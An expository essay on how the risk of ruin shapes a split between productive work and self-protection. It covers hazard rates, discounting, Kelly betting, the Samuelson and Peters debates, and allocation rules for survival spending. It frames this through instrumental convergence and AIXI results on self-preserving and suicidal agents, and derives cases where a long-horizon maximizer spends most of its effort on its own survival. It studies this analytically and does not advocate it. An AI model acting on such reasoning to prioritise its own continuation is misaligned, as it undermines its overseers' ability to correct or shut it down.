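# How the Risk of Ruin Shapes the Split Between Work and Self-Protection

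## What is being divided, and what counts as ruin?

An agent that can go out of existence can spend its resources on what it values or on surviving to produce more of it later. A firm makes this choice when it decides how much cash to keep for a bad year, and a government makes it when it divides its budget between schools and pandemic defences. Actuaries have worked on versions of the problem for more than a century, and economists for about fifty years. Researchers who study artificial agents took it up more recently and use much the same mathematics.

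Suppose a furniture maker works alone in a wooden building, has no insurance and no savings to rebuild with, and cares only about how many chairs the workshop produces. Every working hour goes either to making chairs or to preventing fires. Making chairs is object-level work, the activity that directly produces what the agent values. Preventing fires is self-protection, the use of resources to lower the probability of ruin. The protection share, s, is the fraction of resources that goes to self-protection, which leaves 1 − s for object-level work. Five hours of fire prevention in a fifty-hour week is a share of 0.1. Raising the share makes the building safer but reduces the number of chairs made that week, down to none at a share of one.

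How large a share of effort is best spent on self-protection matters to instrumental convergence, a thesis about artificial agents. The thesis is that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means, such as survival and resources. A chair maker and a poet would both prefer that their building not burn, but we can't infer from that preference alone whether either would give up 2% or 90% of the week to prevent a fire. Living with a machine that puts modest effort into its own survival would be very different from living with one that puts nearly all its effort into it.

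### Ruin and lesser losses

Ruin is a state the agent cannot leave and in which it produces nothing more of what it values. A fire that closes the workshop for three months may be a terrible loss, but it is not ruin, because chair-making resumes afterwards.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, formalized this idea for AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent that chooses its actions to collect as much reward as possible. They defined death in two ways. In the first, the agent receives no further input, and the probability of this is the amount by which the probabilities of all possible next inputs fall short of one. In the second, the agent enters a state that it can never leave and in which every reward is zero. They proved that any plan of action has the same value under both definitions, so a value-maximizing agent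 would behave identically under either.

That zero has an odd consequence. Martin and colleagues considered an agent that knows how its environment works. If no reward is negative and some alternative has positive value, the agent never takes an action that leads to certain, immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever it has one. Adding a constant to every reward normally makes no difference to what a reward-maximizing agent does. Here it can turn a self-preserving agent into a suicidal one, because death stays at zero while everything else moves. (The proofs concern certain death only. They give no figure for what the agent would pay to shave a little off a small risk.)

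An agent's stake in survival is therefore what it expects if it continues minus what it gets if it does not. Suppose the furniture maker cared about how many chairs the village has, regardless of who makes them, and a rival would make up the shortfall after a fire. The loss from the fire would then be much smaller than the workshop's whole future output, and the fire might not count as ruin. Standard models assign zero value to the ruined state and a positive value to continued output, which gives every agent in them some reason to survive.

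Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker drew a further distinction in 1972 between self-protection, which lowers the probability of a loss, and self-insurance, which lowers its size. *Prevention and Precaution*, by Courbage, Peter and colleagues, classes both as prevention. Sweeping up wood shavings is self-protection against fire, and keeping half of the tools in another shed is self-insurance.

The distinction needs care when the loss is ruin. Ruin, as defined, leaves nothing, so its size can't be reduced. But a measure that shrinks an ordinary loss may keep it from becoming ruinous. If the tools in the shed would let the furniture maker start again, the shed has lowered the probability of ruin. It therefore counts as self-protection against ruin, even though it does nothing to prevent fires. A firm's cash reserve works the same way.

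Ehrlich and Becker also conjectured that the incentive to self-protect depends little on attitudes to risk, and could be as strong in people who like gambling as in people who avoid it. An agent with no dislike of risk can still have ample reason to protect itself, because ruin lowers its average payoff.

### How small risks add up

The hazard rate, h, is the probability of ruin per unit of time, given survival so far. If the agent faces a risk p of ruin in each period, its chance of surviving n periods is (1 − p)ⁿ, because it has to get through every one of them. With a risk of 1% per period, its chance of surviving 100 periods is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

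| Risk per period | Survives 100 periods | Survives 1,000 periods | Survives 10,000 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | effectively 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The 37% recurs because survival always falls to roughly that level once the number of periods reaches 1/p, which is also the average time to ruin. Cutting the risk tenfold makes the expected life ten times longer, but under any constant risk above zero, ruin eventually comes with probability one. The agent can survive forever only if the risk keeps falling fast enough. For example, an agent whose risk starts at 1% and halves every period has about a 98% chance of never being ruined.

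A hazard rate also means little without its unit of time. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives the example of an engineering process that runs in one-hour steps and has a 70% chance of lasting 20 years. Its risk of ending works out at about two in a million per hour, or 1.8% per year, and only the hourly figure sounds negligible.

### What continued existence is worth

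To compare ways of dividing its resources, the agent needs a single number for each. The usual choice is expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, defined an agent's value as the expected sum of its future rewards. He restricted the agent to a finite lifetime because the sum might not converge over an infinite one.

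Either a constant risk of ruin or discounting can remove that difficulty. The discount rate, ρ, is how quickly the value the agent places on output falls with delay, apart from any risk of ruin. A long-horizon maximizer maximizes expected total value with a discount rate at or near zero, so a chair in a hundred years counts for about as much as a chair today.

Now suppose the agent produces a steady output y per year. Output at time t arrives only if the agent has survived until then, and under a constant hazard the chance of that is e^(−ht). Discounting shrinks whatever arrives by a further factor of e^(−ρt). The expected contribution of each moment is the product of the three, and adding up all moments from now on gives

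V = ∫₀^∞ y · e^(−ρt) · e^(−ht) dt = y/(ρ + h).

If the workshop makes 100 chairs a year, faces a hazard of 1% and does not discount the future, V is 100/0.01, or 10,000 chairs, because the workshop survives for a century on average. With a discount rate of 4%, V falls to 100/(0.01 + 0.04), or 2,000 chairs.

The version for separate periods uses a discount factor γ, the value today of one unit of reward next period. The agent collects r now and survives to the next period with probability 1 − p. If it does survive, its position is exactly what it was before, so V = r + γ(1 − p)V, and solving for V gives

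V = r/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

With r = 100, p = 1% and γ = 1 this is again 10,000.

The formula assumes that each period's reward arrives before that period's risk. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) puts the risk first, in a method for training simulated bodies to walk, among other tasks. A survival chance α multiplies both the current reward and the discount factor. For a constant α = 1 − p, this gives αr/(1 − γα), or 9,900 in the example, so the order hardly matters when the risk per period is small. The size of the reward matters more. The paper shows that, with the objective suitably scaled, adding a constant to every reward adds that constant times the probability of survival. Raising all rewards while ruin stays at zero therefore makes survival more attractive, which is the mechanism behind the suicidal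 agents described earlier with the sign reversed.

The hazard h and the discount rate ρ appear in y/(ρ + h) only as a sum. Each reduces the weight on output by a constant factor per year of delay, and the two factors multiply into one. An agent with a 1% discount rate and no risk therefore values a given stream of output as much as an agent with no discounting and a 1% hazard. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains agents by reward, has long used this equivalence. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) describes one interpretation of the discount factor γ, in which the agent has a 1 − γ chance at every step of entering a zero-reward state it cannot leave, which is equivalent to ruin. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) gives the general rule that the weight on a reward at time t equals the probability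 that the process has not ended by then. A constant rate of ending produces exponential discounting.

The equivalence has a limit, and it falls just where self-protection begins. As the 2021 paper points out, γ is the same for every state and action, so it can misrepresent an agent whose chance of ending depends on what it does. A self-protecting agent is in that position. It can pay for a lower h, while no amount of fire prevention will make it more patient. If Y is what the agent could produce by working full time, and h(s) is the hazard that remains at protection share s, the quantity to maximize is

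V(s) = (1 − s)Y/(ρ + h(s)).

Suppose that giving a tenth of the week to fire prevention halves the furniture maker's hazard. Output drops to 90 chairs a year and h drops to 0.5%. Without discounting, the expected total rises from 10,000 chairs to 18,000. At a discount rate of 4%, the total is 2,000 with or without fire prevention, and at a higher rate the furniture maker would lose by the change.

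Governments also add hazard to impatience. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (February 2026), the UK finance ministry's guidance for comparing costs and benefits in different years, combines 0.5% a year for pure impatience with 1% for catastrophic risk. Another 2% for rising incomes brings the standard rate to 3.5%. The 1% covers disruptions less severe than the end of society, such as natural disasters, and includes a small premium because the benefits of public projects tend to rise and fall with national income. It is therefore not an estimate of the chance that British society ends in a given year, which would imply only a 37% chance of lasting a century.

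In June 2026, *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report for the Treasury, recommended a different structure. In its calculation, the prospect of rare disasters takes half a percentage point off the risk-free part of the rate. Catastrophe raises the discount rate in one scheme and lowers it in the other because the two schemes cover different kinds of catastrophe. A disaster that leaves nobody to benefit makes future benefits count for less, and only this kind is ruin and belongs in h. If people survive but are much poorer, future benefits count for more, because an extra pound does more good to someone who has little money.

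### The gambler's ruin

A constant hazard suits a workshop that might burn down on any day, but it suits a gambler less well, because a gambler's danger depends on how much money is left. Blaise Pascal put a problem of this sort to Pierre de Fermat in 1656, and Christiaan Huygens published a version the following year. The modern gambler's ruin result is that a player with finite money who keeps betting fixed stakes at fair odds, against an opponent with unlimited money, will go broke with probability one. The player loses nothing on an average bet, but the player's fortune drifts up and down and cannot recover once it reaches zero.

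A player with 10 coins and an opponent with 90 bet one coin at a time on fair tosses until one of them holds all 100. Because every toss is fair, the player's average holding at the end must equal the 10 coins at the start. The player can finish only with 100 coins or none, so the chance of winning everything is 10% and the chance of going broke is 90%. Against an opponent with 990 coins, the player's chance of going broke is 99%.

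Favourable odds make ruin much less likely. If the player wins each toss with probability 60%, the chance of ever going broke, even against an opponent with unlimited money, is (0.4/0.6)¹⁰, or about 1.7%. Starting with 20 coins instead of 10 reduces it to 0.03%. A reserve is therefore a powerful form of self-protection for anyone with an edge. The Swedish actuary Filip Lundberg built this idea into his 1903 model of an insurance company, from which ruin theory descends. This protection depends on the stakes staying small. A gambler who raises the stake to a fixed fraction of the bankroll after each win, and does not lower it after a loss, will eventually go broke even if every bet is favourable.

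## Must someone who maximizes over many bets avoid ruin?

A gambler who stakes only a fixed fraction of their remaining money can avoid ruin during a run of losses, because the stake shrinks as the money does. Suppose a gambler with £100 can bet repeatedly, with a 0.6 probability of winning each round. A win pays an amount equal to the stake, and a loss forfeits the stake.

Staking everything produces the most money on average. Each pound becomes two pounds with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise, so expected wealth grows by a factor of 1.2 a round and reaches £619 after ten rounds. But a single loss ends the game, and the chance of winning all ten rounds is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The £619 average combines a 0.6% chance of £102,400 with a 99.4% chance of nothing.

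With a stake of 20%, a win multiplies wealth by 1.2 and a loss multiplies it by 0.8. Expected wealth grows by only 4% a round, to £148 after ten rounds. The most likely outcome, six wins and four losses, leaves £122, or about 2% growth a round. If money is perfectly divisible, the gambler can never reach zero, because each loss takes a fifth of what remains.

The gap between the average and the typical outcome widens quickly. In the table, "typical" wealth is what the gambler has after winning exactly 60 of 100 rounds.

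| Stake | Average wealth after 100 rounds | Typical wealth after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | £724 | £450 |
| 20% | £5,050 | £749 |
| 39% | £183,000 | £99 |
| 50% | £1.4 million | £3 |
| 100% | £8.3 billion | £0 |

Average wealth rises with the stake, but typical wealth is highest when the gambler stakes 20% of their money on each bet. Beyond about 39%, their money shrinks towards zero with probability one, even though every bet is favourable. Only a 100% stake can bring it to exactly zero, so holding back 1% would be enough to avoid ruin in the strict sense. The reason to hold back 80% must be that it makes typical wealth grow fastest.

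### The Kelly stake

Suppose the gambler stakes a fraction f each time and wins W of n rounds. The order of wins and losses makes no difference, and the £100 becomes 100 × (1 + f)^W × (1 − f)^(n−W). Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, and dividing by n gives the growth rate per round. As n increases, the law of large numbers brings W/n close to the probability of winning, p, so the growth rate approaches

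G(f) = p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

The slope of G is p/(1 + f) − (1 − p)/(1 − f). Setting it to zero gives p(1 − f) = (1 − p)(1 + f), so f = 2p − 1. With p = 0.6, the best stake is 20% and G is 0.0201, which matches the growth of about 2% a round found above.

John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, derived this rule while looking for a new meaning for a quantity in communication theory. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) imagined a gambler who hears baseball results over a noisy private wire before the bookmakers do. The fastest rate at which the gambler's money can grow equals the rate at which the wire transmits information. A wire that is right 60% of the time carries about 0.029 bits per game, so at best the gambler's money typically doubles every 34 games.

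Kelly knew that staking everything maximizes expected capital, but called this "little comfort" to a gambler who would probably be broke. He proved that in an endless game, a gambler who bets the best fraction of his capital will eventually, with probability one, get ahead of a gambler who bets any other fixed fraction, and stay ahead. He left open whether a strategy that varies the fraction might do better.

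The rule depends on reinvestment, not on how much the gambler values money. Kelly showed this with a gambler whose wife allows him one dollar a week for betting and forbids him to reinvest his winnings. This gambler should bet the whole dollar on whatever has the highest expected return. His gains add up instead of multiplying, a loss costs him only that week's dollar, and he too will eventually be ahead of anyone who bets differently.

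Five years later, in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games*, Breiman studied strategies that change the stake from round to round. His first main result is that, as the target fortune becomes very large, no strategy has a shorter expected time to reach it than Kelly's, given a technical condition on the odds. His second is that the ratio of any rival's fortune to the Kelly bettor's converges to a finite limit, which is zero if the rival's strategy never comes close to Kelly's.

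The second result is stronger than a comparison of growth rates. Finkelstein and Whitley (1981), in *Optimal strategies for repeated games*, pointed out that a fortune that stays at 1 and a fortune that grows as e^√n both have a long-run growth rate of zero per round, although the second grows without limit. They also proved that the expected ratio of a rival's fortune to the Kelly bettor's is at most one after any number of rounds.

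In the 60% game, the expected ratio of a rival's fortune to the Kelly bettor's is exactly one for every fixed stake, including 100%, so this measure doesn't count against the all-in gambler. After one winning round the all-in gambler has 2/1.2 = 1.67 times as much as the Kelly bettor, and after a loss he has nothing, so the expected ratio is 0.6 × 1.67 = 1. Finkelstein and Whitley got a stronger result by inverting the ratio. They showed that the Kelly bettor's fortune divided by the rival's has an expected value above one unless the two strategies are the same.

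Another of their examples shows how much the Kelly rule can reduce expected gains. A fair coin determines the returns on two investments. On heads, the first gains 100 times the money invested and the second loses ten times the money invested. On tails, the first loses everything and the second doubles the money invested. The Kelly rule puts about 54% of the money into the first and 46% into the second, even though the second loses money on average, because it pays out when the first is wiped out. The expected gain is 24.7 times the money invested, about half the 49.5 times expected from putting everything into the first.

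The rule also doesn't remove the risk of heavy losses. In the 60% game, a Kelly bettor has about an 18% chance of being behind after 100 rounds. *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (Ziemba, 2016) describes a simulation in which 1,000 gamblers each started with $1,000 and made 700 bets with an average return of 14% on the stake. The median gambler finished with $17,269, and 166 multiplied their money more than a hundredfold, but 130 failed to finish ahead and the unluckiest was left with $18. When the gamblers staked half as much, only 46 failed to finish ahead and the worst result was $145, but only one gambler multiplied their money a hundredfold.

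Ziemba also considered money that comes in indivisible units. A Kelly bettor who rounds stakes down never bets the last unit, but may be left with one unit and no permissible bet. The bettor is not bankrupt but can never win again, which amounts to ruin.

### Samuelson's objection

Kelly conceded that if the game stopped after a set number of bets, the right stake would depend on how the gambler valued a fortune compared with being broke. The economist Paul Samuelson based his criticism on this point in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, first published in 1971 and reprinted in 2011. He accepted that over a long enough sequence the Kelly bettor is virtually certain to end up richer than someone using another strategy, but denied that this makes the Kelly stake even approximately optimal for someone with different preferences, however long the sequence. A strategy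 that almost always finishes ahead can still have a lower average if it falls far enough behind in the remaining cases.

A gambler who cares only about expected money is the extreme case. With one round left and wealth w, staking a fraction f of it gives expected wealth of w(1 + 0.2f), which is largest when f is 1. Wealth w with one round left is therefore worth 1.2w. With two rounds left, the gambler maximizes the expected value of 1.2 times next round's wealth. The constant 1.2 does not affect the choice, so the best stake is again 100%. The same reasoning applies to any number of rounds, so the gambler always stakes everything.

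This gambler's calculation covers the whole game and counts ruin in full, as a 40% chance each round of losing everything the money could have become. Betting everything still raises the expected total, because a win doubles the money available for all later rounds and 0.6 × 2 is more than 1. For the furniture maker in the previous section, by contrast, a year's output of chairs did not make the workshop any larger, so accepting a risk of fire brought no chance of doubling future output.

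The argument needs a last round to start from. If the game never ends, an all-in gambler will go broke with probability one and never spend any winnings, but a Kelly bettor will never spend any either. So if money is useful only after the betting stops, neither strategy makes sense in an endless game.

Most people would refuse the all-in bet because an extra pound does them less good when they are rich. Economists represent this with a concave utility function, one that flattens as wealth rises. A common family is u(w) = w^(1−η)/(1−η), where η measures aversion to risk. At η = 0 utility is money itself, and as η approaches 1 the function behaves like the logarithm, which gives the Kelly stake. For other values, the best stake in the 60% game satisfies

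(1 + f)/(1 − f) = 1.5^(1/η).

A gambler with η = 0.5, whose utility rises with the square root of wealth, should stake 38%, and one with η = 2 should stake 10%. These stakes don't depend on the number of rounds, so a longer game doesn't move either gambler closer to Kelly's 20%. Every gambler in this family with η above zero avoids staking everything, because the value of an extra pound grows without limit as wealth approaches zero.

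Holding some wealth back each round may not help much. At η = 0.25, a gambler is risk-averse and maximizes expected utility by staking 67% of their wealth each round. Typical wealth then shrinks by about 13% a round, so the gambler will almost certainly end up with next to nothing if the game is long.

The effect is stronger when money stops being useful beyond some amount. Suppose the gambler needs £200 for an operation and has no use for more. With one round available, the only sensible plan is to stake the full £100, which succeeds 60% of the time. With three rounds, the gambler can stake £50 first. If that bet wins, the gambler has £150 and can stake £50 to reach £200, then stake the remaining £100 if the second bet loses. If the first bet loses, the gambler must stake everything in each of the next two rounds and win both. The plan succeeds whenever the gambler wins at least two of the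 three rounds, which has a probability of 64.8%.

Breiman solved this kind of problem for any number of rounds. With 101 rounds, the best chance of doubling the money is the chance of winning at least 51 of them, about 98%. More rounds let a gambler with a limited goal bet more carefully, but they don't change how a gambler who wants as much money as possible bets. Breiman also proved that in long games the fixed Kelly stake gives nearly the same chance of reaching the target as the best plan.

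Samuelson reached a related conclusion for utility that has an upper limit and stays finite at zero wealth. No fixed fraction is optimal for a gambler with this kind of utility. The best strategy usually takes less risk than Kelly's at high wealth and more at low wealth, as the gambler with £50 and two rounds left does.

Ziemba agreed that Samuelson was right in theory, but replied that supporters of the Kelly rule had never claimed it was optimal for every utility function. The remaining dispute was about the rule's practical value for investors who want long-run growth and can bear large swings.

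### Averages over time

The physicist Ole Peters has tried to justify the Kelly stake without appealing to preferences. Expected wealth is an average over many imagined gamblers playing in parallel, while a real gambler plays one sequence of rounds. In the 60% game, the average over gamblers differs from one gambler's average over time because it depends on a few enormous fortunes that a single gambler will almost surely never see. Physicists call a process ergodic when these two averages match, and wealth that is multiplied each round is not ergodic. *Menger 1934 revisited* (2011) attributes the difference to the order of two limits. The answer depends on whether the number of gamblers or the number of rounds goes to infinity first.

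Peters concludes that a gambler should maximize growth over time. For bets that multiply wealth, this means maximizing expected logarithmic utility, as *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* acknowledges. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) goes further, claiming that people who maximize the expectation of almost any other utility function are guaranteed to lose utility over time. Taken literally, that is false in the 60% game. A gambler with η = 2 stakes 10%, and both wealth and utility rise in the long run with probability one. The gambler's wealth only grows more slowly than the Kelly bettor's, which Samuelson never denied.

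*'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (2023) accuses Peters of quoting economists out of context and of attributing to economics an assumption of ergodicity that he does not clearly define. A simpler reply to Peters is that someone who wants to maximize their expected money at the end of the game isn't making a mistake about averages. The time average describes what will probably happen to that person, but it doesn't follow that they should want something else.

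There are also long-run standards other than growth. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* takes the same 60% bet and divides the average logarithmic growth by its standard deviation, and by that measure the best stake is zero.

Peters's theory may still describe how people behave. In a 2021 experiment, *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, participants acted roughly as if they had logarithmic utility when gambles multiplied their wealth and linear utility when gambles added to it. This fits a preference for growth over time, but it doesn't show that a maximizer has to choose the same way.

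### The unlikely runs that decide the stake

*The Importance of Unlikely Events* (Eden, Samuelson and Steiner, 2026) gives a general answer to which runs of luck long-horizon maximizers plan for, if not the typical one. (Samuelson here is Larry Samuelson of Yale, not Paul.) In the model, an investor chooses an action once and keeps to it. Each period multiplies wealth by an amount that depends on the action and on chance, and only final wealth matters. A fixed stake in the 60% game fits the model as long as it is below 100%, because every outcome has to leave some money. By ruin they mean wealth that dwindles towards zero, which is a looser definition than having exactly zero.

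The analysis starts with how rare an unusual run is. Let x be the share of rounds won. Over a long game of T rounds, the probability of a win rate near x is roughly e^(−I(x)T), where I(x) is called the rate function. For independent bets in the 60% game it is

I(x) = x ln(x/0.6) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/0.4).

The function is zero at 60%, the typical win rate, and positive everywhere else. At 69% it is about 0.017, so each additional 100 rounds makes a win rate that high nearly six times less likely.

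Wealth also changes exponentially. At win rate x it grows at the rate r(f, x) = x ln(1 + f) + (1 − x) ln(1 − f) per round. Multiplying the size of the utility at each win rate by the probability of that win rate gives its contribution to expected utility, which is roughly

e^([(1 − η) r(f, x) − I(x)]T).

When T is large, the win rate with the largest exponent outweighs all the others combined. The investor can therefore ignore almost every possible future and choose the best stake for that win rate.

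The win rate that dominates depends on the investor's risk aversion, η. When η is below 1, utility has no upper limit, and a lucky run dominates because its payoff is large enough to outweigh its rarity. The investor then values a stake at the largest value of r(f, x) − I(x)/(1 − η) over all x. When η is above 1, utility has an upper limit but falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so an unlucky run dominates. The value of a stake is then the smallest value of r(f, x) + I(x)/(η − 1) over all x. An investor who knows the true odds therefore acts like an optimist if moderately risk-averse and like a pessimist if highly risk-averse.

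Eden and colleagues show that each of these investors makes the Kelly bet for the win rate that dominates. The table applies their result to the 60% game, with η = 0 as a limiting case.

| Risk aversion η | Win rate that dominates | Best stake | Typical growth per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | ruin |
| 0.25 | 84% | 67% | −13% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 38% | 0.1% |
| 1 (Kelly) | 60% | 20% | 2.0% |
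| 2 | 55% | 10% | 1.5% |

Over 1,000 rounds, the investor with η = 0.5 gets about 98% of their expected utility from games with at least 663 wins, which happen about once in 40,000 games. In nearly all the others, the investor would have done better with a smaller stake.

If good and bad rounds tend to cluster, a long game contains fewer effectively independent draws, so unusual win rates are more likely. The rate function falls even though the typical win rate stays the same. An investor with η above 1 is worse off because long unlucky runs become more likely.

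The investors in the table are driven either by hope of a fortune or by fear of ruin. Eden and colleagues also study utility functions with no upper or lower limit, such as u(w) = w − 1/w. An investor with this function cares almost only about expected money when rich, and is desperate to avoid losses when nearly broke. Expected utility then depends on two unlikely win rates, one lucky and one unlucky, and is roughly the difference between two exponentials. If the term for the lucky rate grows faster, the investor can treat the risk of ruin as negligible, but otherwise fear of ruin determines every choice.

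The best action solves what the authors call a ruin-robust growth program. The investor maximizes the growth rate that a purely hopeful investor would see, on condition that the fearful term does not grow faster than the hopeful one. In the 60% game, the expected value of w grows by a factor of 1 + 0.2f per round, and the expected value of 1/w changes by a factor of (1 − 0.2f)/(1 − f²). The condition is that the first factor be at least as large as the second, which simplifies to

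0.4 − f − 0.2f² ≥ 0.

The largest stake that satisfies this condition is about 37%, down from 100%. Guarding against an outcome that almost never happens therefore reduces the growth of expected wealth from 20% a round to about 7%.

The paper's example uses a stock that gains 10% in 95% of periods and loses 80% in the other 5%, and cash that loses 3% every period. An investor who cared only about expected money would put everything in the stock. The investor with u(w) = w − 1/w puts 87% in the stock. An observer who saw only the usual prosperous histories would think this investor was indifferent to risk, and would be puzzled that they kept 13% in cash.

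Eden and colleagues then ask what perfect information would be worth. Suppose the investor could learn before the game what share of the rounds would be wins, but not which ones. If the horizon were long enough, investors with any constant η would refuse to give up even a tiny fraction of their growth rate for this knowledge. The investor with η = 0.5 already stakes the right amount for games with a 69% win rate, which account for nearly all the expected utility. The information would greatly improve the result of an ordinary game, with a 60% win rate, but such games contribute almost nothing to expected utility. It may still be worth a one-off payment, since its value is zero only when measured as a growth rate.

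The authors do not insist that anyone ought to reason this way. They leave open whether maximizing expected utility is still rational over very long horizons, where choices depend on events that almost never occur. Nobody can observe how rare those events are, so the investor has to infer their odds from a model, and any error in those odds leads to an error in the size of the stake.

For the investor who feels both hope and fear, information does have value. In the stock example, the growth rate that the investor considers equivalent to the gamble rises with information from about 4.3% to 5.4% per period. But the investor can get the same improvement by dividing the money into two funds and never moving any between them. In the 60% game, one fund could stake 99% of its money every round and the other 10%. The first will almost certainly dwindle to nothing but preserves the chance of an enormous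 fortune. The second will almost certainly grow and keeps total wealth away from zero.

The size of the protected fund doesn't affect the long-run growth rates, so even £1 of the £100 would be enough, although a larger fund would give more security over any finite number of rounds. Protection is this cheap because losses in the first fund cannot reduce the second. A furniture maker whose tools and stock could all burn in one fire has no second fund, and must pay for fire prevention every year.

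## How much should go to lowering a risk that recurs in every period?

The furniture maker raised the workshop's expected output from 10,000 chairs to 18,000 by spending a tenth of the week on fire prevention, which halved the hazard. A second tenth might raise it further. But at some point another hour of sweeping up shavings must lose more chairs than it saves, and a short derivation shows where.

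### Deriving the allocation rule

The furniture maker maximizes the expected total from the first section, V(s) = (1 − s)Y/(ρ + h(s)), where h(s) is the hazard that remains at protection share s. Full-time output Y multiplies every option equally, so it can't affect the choice. Taking logarithms of the rest leaves

ln(1 − s) − ln(ρ + h(s)).

A small increase in s lowers the first term at the rate 1/(1 − s), because there is less output. It also raises the whole expression at the rate −h′(s)/(ρ + h), because the workshop lasts longer. (The slope h′ is negative, so this is a gain.) At the best share the loss and the gain are equal:

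1/(1 − s) = −h′(s)/(ρ + h).

The elasticity of protection, ε, is the percentage fall in the hazard from a 1% rise in protection spending, such as a rise from 10% of the week to 10.1%. In symbols it is −s·h′(s)/h. Multiplying both sides of the condition by s therefore gives the allocation rule:

s/(1 − s) = ε · h/(ρ + h).

The left side is the number of hours spent on protection for each hour of object-level work. A positive discount rate makes the last fraction smaller than one and so lowers the share. For a long-horizon maximizer with ρ = 0 the fraction equals one, and if ε is the same at every level of spending, the rule becomes

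s = ε/(1 + ε).

The agent should spend half its resources on survival if ε is 1, a fifth if ε is 0.25, and an eleventh if ε is 0.1. These shares don't depend on the level of danger. A constant elasticity means that h = c·s^(−ε), where c measures how dangerous the surroundings are. Doubling c halves the expected total at every possible share, so the best share stays the same. A workshop in a dry forest and one beside a river should spend the same fraction of the week on fire prevention if a 1% increase in effort reduces the risk of fire by the same percentage in both.

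The next table takes ε = 0.25 and a hazard of 1% when the protection share is 20%.

| Protection share | Chairs per year | Expected life in years | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 71 | 6,700 |
| 20% | 80 | 100 | 8,000 |
| 50% | 50 | 126 | 6,300 |
| 90% | 10 | 146 | 1,500 |
| 100% | 0 | 150 | 0 |

Although the furniture maker in the table doesn't discount the future at all, spending everything on survival still isn't justified, because the expected total is the workshop's expected life in years multiplied by the chairs it makes per year. If the share spent on survival is 100%, the workshop lasts longest but makes no chairs. Raising the share from 20% to 50% lengthens the workshop's expected life by 26% but cuts its yearly output by 37.5%.

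A model of health spending leads to the same rule. *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (Hall and Jones, 2007) considers a person who divides a constant income between health care and consumption, faces the same risk of death at every age and does not discount the future. Lifetime utility is life expectancy multiplied by the utility of a year's consumption. At the optimum, the ratio of health spending to consumption equals the elasticity of life expectancy with respect to health spending divided by the elasticity of utility with respect to consumption. If utility is proportional to consumption, the elasticity of utility is one and the result is the allocation rule at ρ = 0.

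Their version also covers agents who get diminishing returns from more output in a given year. Suppose the utility of a year is 1 − 1/c, which is zero when consumption c is 1 and never rises above 1. The elasticity of this function is 1/(c − 1), so it falls from 1 to 0.25 to 0.1 as consumption rises from 2 to 5 to 11. If the health elasticity stays at 0.25, the best share to spend on survival rises from 20% to 50% to 71%. The share rises because a third car adds little to a rich person's year, while another year of life adds as much as the last one did. Hall and Jones used this effect to argue that growing American health spending could be rational, and projected a best share above 30% by the middle of the century.

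The result depends on how much better a year of life is than death. Adding a constant to the utility of every year makes survival more valuable compared with consumption, for the same reason that adding a constant to every reward changed the behaviour of the artificial agents in the first section. The result also depends on the agent's goal within each period. An agent that wants one good chair a year should put much more effort into protecting itself than one that wants as many chairs as possible, even if neither discounts the future.

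### If protection keeps working

The assumption of constant elasticity makes protection less and less effective per hour. Halving the hazard at ε = 0.25 takes sixteen times as much spending. A more generous assumption is that each additional percentage point of the week cuts whatever hazard remains by the same proportion, about k per cent:

h = h₀ · exp(−ks).

Here h₀ is the hazard with no protection at all. The ratio −h′/h equals k at every share, so without discounting the condition for the best share is 1/(1 − s) = k, which gives

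s = 1 − 1/k

whenever k is greater than 1. At lower values of k the agent should spend nothing on protection. The initial hazard cancels again. The best share is 50% at k = 2, 80% at k = 5 and 95% at k = 20. If every tenth of the week halves the furniture maker's hazard, k is about 6.9 and the best share is 86%.

With k = 5 and an initial hazard of 5%, an unprotected workshop makes 100 chairs a year and has an expected total of 2,000. If it puts 80% into protection, it makes only 20 a year, but its hazard falls to 0.09% and its expected total rises to about 21,800. An agent in this position that values only chairs would therefore look obsessed with survival to anyone who watched it for a week.

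The two assumptions can be hard to tell apart in practice. Suppose an agent already spends 10% of its resources on protection and finds that spending 1% more on it would lower the hazard by 0.5%. If the elasticity is constant, ε is 0.5 and the best share is a third. If the hazard falls exponentially, the elasticity is ks, so k is 5 and the best share is 80%. The measurement fits both assumptions, which differ only in how well protection would work at levels of spending nobody has tried.

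Some protection also does nothing until there is enough of it. If a sprinkler system takes 30% of the workshop's resources and cuts the hazard from 1% to 0.1%, putting 29% into an unfinished system reduces expected output from 10,000 chairs to 7,100. One more percentage point raises it to 70,000. A furniture maker who tried small amounts of protection and checked whether each one helped would stop at zero. In *Risk Aversion and Optimal Prevention*, Zhang, Peter and colleagues (2026) study technologies with such thresholds, for which setting a slope to zero may fail to find the best level. Even without a threshold, the simplest economic model of self-protection need not have a single well-behaved peak, as Peter (2025) points out in *The Self-Protection Problem*.

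### Output that compounds

So far a chair made this year has done nothing to increase next year's output. Now suppose that the furniture maker reinvests everything in tools and benches, so that the workshop's wealth grows at the rate g(1 − s), and cares only about wealth at some distant date T. A fire still leaves nothing. Wealth at T, if the workshop survives, is proportional to e^(g(1−s)T), and the chance of surviving is e^(−h(s)T). Expected wealth is therefore proportional to

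e^([g(1 − s) − h(s)]T).

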